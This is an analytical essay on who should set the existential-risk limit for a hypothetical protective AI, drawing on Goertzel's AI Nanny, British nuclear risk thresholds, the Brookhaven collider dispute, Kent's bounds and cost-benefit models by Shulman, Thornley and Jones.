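# Who should set the level of existential risk that a protective AI tolerates

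## The question and a case to test the answers on

A protective AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence with the power and the mandate to prevent existential catastrophes, including those caused by people. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Writers on the subject propose a protective AI because some technologies, such as engineered viruses or AI itself, may eventually let a small group cause such a catastrophe faster than governments can respond.

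Whoever built a protective AI would have to give it a risk limit, the highest existential risk it may leave in place, per year or per activity. Lowering the limit reduces the chance that everyone dies but requires more bans and surveillance. People disagree about what the limit should be, and at least as much about who should set it.

### What the machine would do

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance and in command of a very large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from rewriting those goals or taking any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of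 it in advance. Goertzel disliked the idea but compared it to government, as something offensive but necessary, given that technology lets people do more and more damage with less and less money and education. A journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a permanent version, which would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the milder claim that safe and powerful AI could automate preventive measures against other catastrophes.

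Goertzel's list of goals includes no figure for how much existential risk the protective AI may leave in place. It needs one because some risk will always remain. The background risk is the existential risk per year that remains after the AI has done everything its mandate permits.

Ordering the machine to bring background risk down to zero would give it what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "an impossible target". *What is existential security*, an essay built around passages from his book *The Precipice*, quotes this view and his warning that attempts to reach zero may well backfire. An example in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) shows why zero is impossible, though Greaves uses it for another purpose. Helping somebody across a road slightly alters which people come to exist in the future, and there is some chance that this leads to a permanent world tyranny a century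 later. Refusing to help carries the same sort of chance, so a machine ordered to allow no existential risk would have to forbid both.

The restrictions become burdensome long before that point. Watching for asteroids costs money but restricts hardly anybody. Closing a virus laboratory stops its staff from working, and making sure that nobody has a secret laboratory means looking inside people's homes.

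Greaves points out that extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. A permanent tyranny, or a collapse to subsistence with no recovery, might also be about as bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and has no realistic way to get it back, perhaps while living in material comfort. A protective AI that enforced a very strict limit, and that nobody could ever replace, would come close to permanently disempowering humanity, so past some point extra strictness may add existential risk. Goertzel's 200-year deadline is one attempt to avoid that.

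### Size, acceptability and authority

"How much existential risk should the AI tolerate?" combines three questions: how large a risk is, how much risk is acceptable, and who has the authority to decide what is acceptable.

Risk analysts often measure the size of a risk by its expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. That measure ignores who bears the danger and who gains. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* accepts that two risks with the same expected harm may be equal in size, but argues that this does not make them equally acceptable. Most people care whether someone seeking a fortune endangers herself or somebody else.

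Deciding what level of existential risk is acceptable doesn't settle who should have the authority to set it. A committee of scientists might pick one in a million a year, the same figure a worldwide referendum would have produced. Someone who thinks the public should decide would still have a complaint against the committee, because nobody held the referendum.

In practice the questions overlap. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report published by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, concluded that every method for finding an acceptable risk favours particular interests, so choosing a method is a political decision about "who should rule and what should matter". The report also warned that people often cannot separate facts from values cleanly, even when they sincerely try. For example, whether a permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe is a question of value, and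 the answer changes the probability of catastrophe that the protective AI calculates.

After reviewing the psychology and politics of risk, Cole and Withey (1981) doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argued that nobody should judge a risk without considering both the benefits of the technology that brings it and the views of everyone who may face it. This directly challenged how regulators worked. By Fischhoff's account, the acceptable level of risk was perhaps the figure they wanted most, because technologies below it could continue without further worry.

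These doubts are reasons against setting a single risk limit for every activity, but the protective AI would still need an instruction. Even if that instruction were to weigh each case on its merits, somebody would have to choose the weights.

### What a yearly risk adds up to

Suppose background risk stays constant at h per year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. When h is small, this is very nearly e^(−hT), and the expected time until catastrophe is 1/h years.

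If h is one in 10,000 per year, expected survival is 10,000 years, but the chance of lasting that long is e^(−1), or about 37%. A minority of very long survivals pulls the average above the median, which is about 6,900 years.

| Background risk per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 550 | 83% | about 1 in 80 million | practically nil | 550 years |
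| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | practically nil | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 1 million years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.99999% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 1 billion years |

The top row is roughly the risk humanity already faces if Ord is right. He put the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. That is 1 in 550 a year if the risk is spread evenly over a hundred years.

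Very little of Ord's total can come from nature. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord reasoned that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes cannot pose a risk as high as 1% a century, since humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries. Under the formula, the chance of surviving that long at 1% a century is about two in a billion. So if Ord's total is even roughly right, a protective AI would put most of its effort into restricting people, because people create most of the danger.

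A constant limit also can't protect humanity forever, however low it is. A risk of one in 10,000 a year is about 1% a century. In passages quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord calls that an excellent start but not enough, because humanity would last only 100 centuries on average. He wants the risk to keep falling. If each century's risk is a tenth lower than the one before (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks across all future centuries add up to only 10%. The essay adds that a constant risk would do as well if it were low enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

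Ord speaks of a "strict risk budget" for the whole future. On this view, a risk limit is a schedule for using that budget, and whoever sets the limit decides how much of it the present generation may use.

### Small permissions and their sum

A limit per activity sets no total. Suppose that the protective AI allows anything whose chance of ending humanity is at most one in a billion a year. With 1,000 such activities under way, each at the limit, they add about one in a million a year to background risk. With 100,000 they add one in 10,000, and humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is down to 37% although every single project has passed the test. (The simple sum assumes that the dangers do not overlap. Where several projects could end the world through the same accident, the total is somewhat lower. It can never be higher than the sum.)

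*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses a model with the same structure, but with actors in place of activities. In the model, each new actor able to end civilisation shortens civilisation's median lifespan, and the lost years count as the existential risk that actor adds. This loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of such actors already present, so a superintelligence adds little risk if many humans can already end civilisation when it arrives.

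The same arithmetic gives an odd result when a protective AI permits projects that each add a one-in-a-billion existential risk per year. If these are the only dangers, the second permit cuts expected survival from a billion years to 500 million, while the thousandth cuts it by only about 1,000 years, from slightly over a million. Both permits add the same yearly risk, but an AI that judged projects by how much they shortened expected survival would become more lenient as the total risk rose.

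A yearly total avoids this, but if it has room for 1,000 projects and 5,000 groups apply, someone has to choose among them.

### The test project

An invented case makes the rival positions easier to compare. In the test project, 10,000 volunteers want to run a one-year experiment worth $1 billion to the world. The protective AI estimates a one in a billion chance that the experiment kills everyone. There are 8.2 billion people, so the expected number of deaths is 8.2.

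The eight expected deaths are an average over two possible outcomes. Almost certainly nobody dies, but otherwise everybody does. The volunteers' share of the expected deaths is 0.00001, so almost all of them are among people who never signed up. If the benefit were spread evenly, each person on Earth would gain about 12 cents. The case assumes the AI's estimate is correct, although whether anyone could confirm a probability that low is a serious question.

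Real experiments have raised the same problem. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay about life under a superintelligence, notes that the Manhattan Project went ahead with the first nuclear explosions despite unresolved concerns that they might ignite the atmosphere. Around 2000, physicists argued over "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that a collider might create and that might set off a runaway reaction. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, remembers that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that one has to weigh a risk by its impact as well as its probability. An upper bound of 2 × 10^−5 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth still allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive, and very roughly 10^13 if future lives count. The test project's one in a billion is 20,000 times lower than that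 bound. At the time of the dispute, Kent asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* for general agreement on acceptable bounds well before any such experiment. Such bounds would be more or less a risk limit.

### Four answers

Almost no published work directly addresses what limit on risk a guardian AI should have. The closest thing in Goertzel's design is the inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose, but it doesn't specify a level of risk.

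*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) comes closer. It calculates how much extinction risk a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who acts for the whole population, would accept in exchange for the growth that transformative AI might bring. The result depends on risk aversion, which means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. When the model's measure of risk aversion is 1.5 or 2, the planner accepts almost no risk of extinction. At 0.7 or 1, the planner accepts much more, because the value of extra consumption then has no ceiling and enough growth can make up for a chance of losing everything. Faster growth also raises the tolerable risk. But this planner is deciding whether to build an AI, whereas a protective AI would need a limit for everything that people do. The model also assumes that a planner makes the choice, so it cannot show whether a planner should.

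Anyone who wants an answer therefore has to draw on work in risk regulation, ethics, economics and alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want). That work yields four candidates for who should set the limit.

- Experts could calculate it, either from the risks that societies already accept or by weighing costs against benefits, with the help of the value of a statistical life (what a population pays for small cuts in each member's risk of death that together prevent one expected death).
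- The public could choose it democratically, an answer that gains support from complaints such as the one in *Democratising Risk* that the expected-value methods of existential risk scholars are hard to justify.
- Each person could decide which risks to accept for themselves, so that other people's projects would need the consent of everyone they endanger.
- The protective AI could follow humanity's extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term from 2004 for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more as they wish to be.

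## Experts set the limit by comparison with accepted risks

Regulators already decide how much danger a nuclear power station or a radioactive waste store may impose on the people around it. Experts could set the protective AI's risk limit by extending those decisions. If a society won't accept more than a tiny chance that a waste store will kill five people, it seems inconsistent to accept a larger chance that a laboratory will kill everybody.

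Experts could also set the limit early. Once an experiment is ready to run, the people who understand it best usually want it to go ahead, and they may judge whatever risk it carries acceptable. A limit set years earlier is harder to change to suit the experiment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise have risk criteria chosen at the planning stage, before anyone analyses a particular risk. They note that researchers are now adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation to advanced AI.

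### How Britain set its nuclear limits

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had run a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station, recommended that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) started from risks people already accepted when it set its main limits on one person's yearly chance of being killed by an industrial plant. Large groups of British workers, even in dangerous trades, ordinarily accepted at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear stations, the limit was 1 in 100,000. HSE called risks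 below one in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, "broadly acceptable" and would not ask for further improvements that cost money.

A risk between the ceiling and the one-in-a-million level is tolerable but not acceptable. People live with it for the sake of some benefit, and the operator must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. A protective AI could also use two limits, forbidding projects above the higher one and ending its scrutiny of projects below the lower one. A project just under the ceiling would still have to become safer. HSE later based its framework for all workplace risks on the nuclear method.

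HSE also faced the problem that small permitted risks add up. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be barely tolerable. By 1992 it had fallen back on a limit for each plant, partly because governments approve stations one at a time.

The figures for individuals can't be applied directly to extinction. An accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody gives each person only a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from it, which is on the edge of broadly acceptable. HSE therefore also looked at the total harm from large accidents. One of its reference points was the cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where safety improvements had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. None of its reference points was an accident that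 could kill anywhere near a whole country's population.

HSE left the final say on whether the benefits of nuclear power justified the risks to Parliament and the public, because the people who have to bear a risk should help to judge it.

### Compton's three in a million

Physicists have several times had to judge a risk of ending the world. Two of these cases show what can happen when nobody has agreed on a limit beforehand.

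During the Manhattan Project, Robert Oppenheimer went to Arthur Compton, who led one of its laboratories, worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the oceans or the air. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells the meeting from Compton's later account. In 1959 Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Buck, he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the calculated chance of global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

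The figure itself is doubtful. Kent found that the Los Alamos study of the question contained physical arguments that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect and a request for further work, but no probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Later retellings also disagree about the number. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in a million, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, a ninth as large.

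Compton apparently never corrected Buck, though, and Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as about the most he could accept in wartime. In an interview for Web of Stories, Edward Teller remembered Compton taking the danger seriously enough to use it as an argument for a separate laboratory. Teller's memory is evidence that Compton was worried, but not that he chose that figure. If Buck's account is right, one scientist picked a limit for the whole world during a secret project, and nobody outside it could question his choice.

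### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together, and a public dispute arose over its safety. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek drew attention to strangelets while trying to calm fears that the collider would make a black hole. The fear was that a strangelet with negative electric charge would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that a surge of media inquiries followed anyway.

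Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that theory and evidence firmly excluded a catastrophe. A catastrophe would require several independent, well-supported theoretical arguments to all be wrong. The dispute was over a further argument they made, based on the Moon.

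Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years, and some of those collisions resemble the collider's. If the collider would make one dangerous strangelet during its planned ten years, between 10,000 and 5 billion should already have come to rest on the Moon, depending on which natural collisions count as similar enough. The Moon still exists, so the collider's chance of making one must be much lower. Under the three sets of assumptions that gave a useful answer, the chance was at most 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 10,000.

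The panel wrote that the two weaker cases left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent answered that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on the risk of destroying the Earth. He later guessed that the panel had been misled by how strongly the Moon's survival counts against a near-certain catastrophe. If the collider were nearly certain to cause one, the Moon should have met 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if the collider's chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

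For its most pessimistic assumptions, the panel relied on a bound that three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, had derived from the observed rate of supernovae. Their main bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million over the ten years. Busza and colleagues described this as a hundred million times below the value that safety required. By that standard, however, a collider would count as safe as long as it was expected to make fewer than one planet-destroying strangelet in its lifetime. Dar and his co-authors made a similar mistake when they wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, because a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

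After Kent objected, the panel revised the paper. It tightened the lunar bounds tenfold, removed the comforting descriptions and said it would not try to decide what bound was acceptable. It still held that the theoretical arguments were enough, which may well be right. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that a later search at the collider found no strangelet candidate. Kent himself says the true risk is zero if current theory is correct.

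Kent objected to how the decision was made. He understood that the American government had authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get new approval after the revision. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still referred readers to the old text. The panel knew a great deal about quarks, but judging whether a risk is small enough takes a different kind of knowledge. Three of its members also worked in the same field as the fourth, whose remarks they were partly there to assess. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to assess the risk against bounds agreed in advance.

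### From five deaths to everybody

Kent then tried to work out what such a bound would be. He starts with a rule for reading upper bounds. If physicists can show only that a risk is no higher than some figure, ask whether you would go ahead if the risk were exactly that figure. If not, the bound alone isn't good enough. (Whether the physicists have the bound right is another matter, and Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for ways in which it could fail.)

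He then multiplies the risk by the world's population, about 6 billion at the time. A risk of 2 in 100 million gives 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the panel's revised bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000.

The leader of the European panel that produced the tighter bound called this multiplication "absurd". The objection is understandable, since 2 in 100 million is about an American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark. Kent defends the multiplication with two assumptions common in risk analysis, that people are normally risk-averse and that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. Together they imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He thinks it clear that no government would have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would draw the line somewhere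 below ten deaths.

The third step is the comparison with an accepted risk. Britain's radiation protection board required the operators of a nuclear waste store to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million. The rule protects the most exposed group, and the accidents it covers would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent takes five:

- One in a million times five deaths is 5 × 10^−6 expected deaths a year.
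- Spread over 6 billion people, the same expected deaths correspond to a chance of about 10^−15 a year of killing everyone.
- Because of risk aversion, the acceptable chance should be well below even that.

The limit for each project is therefore less than one in a million billion per year. At that level, a million permitted projects would together add at most one in a billion per year to background risk, so the problem of many small risks adding up nearly disappears.

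The last step is to count future people. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, extinction now would prevent about 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the number of people alive, and dividing the limit by ten million gives 10^−22 a year. Kent calls this step controversial. The radiation board required equal protection for future people, but a leaking waste store harms people who exist when it leaks, whereas extinction prevents people from existing.

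Even without that step, the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Kent's own guess about the collider would allow up to ten deaths over ten years, or one a year, which is a risk of about 2 in 10 billion a year. That is more than 100,000 times looser than 10^−15. If every casualty at Canvey Island counts as a death, 1,500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year come to 0.3 expected deaths a year, equivalent to an annual chance of about 4 in 100 billion of killing today's 8.2 billion people. Somebody has accepted or might accept each of these limits. The waste store gives the strictest one because regulators demand so much of waste stores, and it isn't obvious that they would demand as much of everything else.

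### The asteroid test

Some of the people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a much simpler rule, under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk humanity already faces from nature. Kent uses a 1994 estimate that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Because humanity might survive the impact, he puts the extinction risk at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. Under the rule, an artificial risk would therefore be acceptable below about one in a billion a year. Under a stricter version, the artificial risk must be very small compared with the natural one.

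The idea has some support in ordinary regulation. HSE defended its one-in-a-million level partly by arguing that it would add very little to the everyday risks of life. But HSE also required a benefit and proper precautions, and the asteroid test requires neither.

Kent sides with those who find the test irrational, though he grants that many thoughtful people accept some version of it. Everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that those deaths were few compared with natural ones. He adds that the asteroid risk isn't strictly unavoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids.

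This last point is a more serious problem for the test than he suggests, because it is hard to see why the number of asteroids should affect which experiments are acceptable. If engineers built a system that stopped every asteroid, the natural risk would fall, and an experiment that had passed the test might then fail it without having become any more dangerous. On a planet with more asteroids, physicists could take bigger risks with everyone's lives and still pass.

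### Benefits and progress

Kent partly accepts the objection that a limit of 10^−15 ignores the benefits of taking the risk. He says his argument about the 120 deaths already allows for benefits, because people would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people even if they knew what physics would gain. But he concedes that a full weighing of risks and benefits might show the limit to be too strict, since basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. Even so, benefits could only justify taking a risk, not make it negligible, which is what the public had been told about the collider's risk.

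The concession matters more for a protective AI than for a collider. If a test of asteroid defences carried a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction but would remove a yearly risk a thousand times larger, Kent's limit would forbid the test and leave humanity in more danger. An AI meant to prevent extinction would need at least an exception for projects that reduce total risk.

Others object that such a strict limit would stop all progress. Kent replies that regulators already apply one-in-a-million limits quite widely, and that nobody has shown that limits many times lower are unachievable for particular dangers. At Brookhaven, more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds far further. He accepts that some interesting experiments would be delayed or never happen. He would reconsider the policy if it proved impossible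 to apply consistently.

For colliders this is a good answer, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years and physicists can count them. A laboratory that alters viruses has no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival, so even very careful staff might be unable to show that the risk was below one in a million billion. A protective AI that applied Kent's limit to every activity would probably have to close such laboratories. It would also struggle to permit much of ordinary life, since even helping someone across a road carries some remote chance of catastrophe. Kent would have to keep his promise to reconsider the limit almost at once.

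Kent also considers the view that survival isn't everything. Many people shorten their lives for pleasure, and perhaps humanity may do the same. He answers that policy counts lives because nearly everyone cares about them, and that no other measure has comparable agreement.

### The test project

The test project's one-in-a-billion risk can go straight into each of these comparisons.

| Limit | Highest chance of killing everyone | Result for the test project |
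|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported figure | 3 in a million | passes by a factor of 3,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk to one person | 1 in a million a year | passes by a factor of 1,000 |
| Asteroid test | about 1 in a billion a year | on the edge |
| Canvey Island, scaled up by deaths | about 4 in 100 billion a year | fails by a factor of about 25 |
| Kent, counting living people | well below 10^−15 a year | fails by a factor of more than a million |
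| Kent, counting future people | well below 10^−22 a year | fails by a factor of more than ten trillion |

The project would also fail the stricter version of the asteroid test. But its 8.2 expected deaths are just under the ten or so that Kent guessed people might tolerate from the collider, so his intuitive test comes close to allowing a project that exceeds the limit from his radiation comparison by a factor of a million.

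Experts can calculate every row of this table better than anyone else. To choose between the rows, they would have to decide whether to look at the risk to each person or the total number of deaths, and whether people who may never exist should count. Knowledge of physics or radiation doesn't settle either question. Kent wrote that policy on the second question should follow the majority view, and that he did not know what that view was.

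## Experts set the limit by weighing costs and benefits

Comparing a new risk with an accepted one gives little information about the new activity's benefits. Economists measure both the risk and the benefits in money, so they need to put a price on small changes in the chance of death.

### From a price to a limit

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this group is $10 million. The VSL is not the price of any particular person's life. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a tiny risk might give everything she owned to escape certain death and still not raise $10 million.

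Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for safety or by observing their choices. For example, they look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, which make them slightly safer, and at how much extra workers earn for the small added danger of servicing nuclear reactors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

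With such a price, a protective AI could keep cutting risk until the next cut would cost more than the value of the lives it would be expected to save. Suppose it can lower background risk in steps of one in a million a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, each step prevents 8,200 expected deaths a year, worth $82 billion at $10 million each. If inspecting virus laboratories achieves the first step for $10 billion, and monitoring every sale of synthetic DNA achieves the second for $60 billion, the AI should do both. But if the third step means searching private homes, and people would pay $300 billion to avoid the searches, it should stop after the second step, and the background risk that remains is the limit.

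The limit therefore depends on how much safety costs, and someone has to put a dollar figure on privacy to find it.

The AI allows a single project if its benefit is greater than p × N × V, where p is the chance of killing everyone, N is the number of people and V is the VSL. The test project's 8.2 expected deaths cost $82 million, against a benefit of $1 billion, so the AI allows it. The AI would still allow the project if the risk were 12 in a billion, or if the VSL were $120 million.

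This is far more permissive than Kent's limit, which the project exceeded by a factor of more than a million. Kent's limit could also have the awkward result of forbidding a slightly risky test of asteroid defences. This approach avoids that by counting the lives saved by the defences as a benefit of the test.

But the rule doesn't limit the total risk. If 100,000 groups proposed projects like this one, each would pass. Together the projects would bring in $100 trillion a year and cause expected deaths valued at $8.2 trillion a year. The benefits would far exceed the costs, even though the annual background risk would rise by one in 10,000 and humanity would probably not last 10,000 years.

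### What Americans should pay for their own safety

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a real budget. They argue that a government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about people alive now.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Working mostly from Ord's estimates, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. By these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

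Their programme includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, steps to make accidental nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, the programme would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that would save an expected 181,500 lives, at about $2.2 million each.

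At the lowest official VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this benefit at 7% a year, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade, which reduces it to $646 billion. That still exceeds the programme's cost, as does the $517 billion share for Americans already alive, who would receive about 80% of the life-years saved.

The weakest number here is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley do not measure. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match the evidence about this one, and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems a modest claim, and the programme would break even at about 0.06 points. Their own best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs, but a reader who doubts that guess has nothing to check it against.

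Shulman and Thornley recommend far less than some longtermists, people especially concerned with the long-run future, would. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects. Shulman and Thornley think voters would remove such a government from office.

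They also think it would add little safety, because the best ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures reduce the risk by less. In their example, a pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the first probability, and a monitoring network halves the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second to the first cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

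This is a good argument about how to spend the next few hundred billion dollars, but it is less helpful for choosing a limit. Even if the programme cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a 1.35% chance of global catastrophe per decade would remain. Under this method, that risk would be too high only if someone found a further reduction worth its cost.

### How much extinction risk growth is worth

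In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for getting richer. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% with each year of use, but each year of use also carries a fixed chance δ of killing everyone. If people use it for T years, they survive with probability e^(−δT) and end up with e^(0.1T) times their original consumption.

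A planner should keep using the AI as long as another year's growth outweighs another year's risk. To compare them, Jones uses the value of a year of life, which he puts at about $250,000 in the United States, or roughly six times an average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. The planner should stop when the ratio reaches 10% divided by δ. If δ is 1%, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

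How soon the ratio reaches that point depends on the curvature of utility, usually written γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit.

At γ = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% and accepted a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, the planner accepts a 2% chance. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never runs the AI at any of these values of γ, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption. Jones says that both values of δ are "completely made up".

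A second version of the model has a single gamble at the start, in which the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently speeds up growth. Jones also lets the AI halve the ordinary death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and he considers the extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
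|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. A year of life gained from a cure offsets a year lost to extinction, regardless of how much people can buy. Jones gives a simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who adds up total wellbeing would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that.

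At γ = 1 or below, the planner would take any gamble for infinite consumption unless extinction were certain. Jones finds this unappealing, as most readers will, and points out that much of economics uses values above 1. But an expert who rejects a value of γ because it allows too much extinction risk already had a view about how much is tolerable before doing the calculation.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on the available choices. Jones's planner must either accept the AI or reject it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets the planner pause to work on safety and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. A protective AI would usually have such alternatives, since it could tell a laboratory to wait or to run its experiment more safely.

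### A sixth of national income

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. Jones starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person ($85,000).

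The idea is older than the worry about AI. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner used the value of life to argue that people should pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Shulman and Thornley cite him as a precedent for their approach, and also for something like the warning that concern for future generations could justify extreme costs.

In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones assumes that people care only about themselves and finds that they should spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade.

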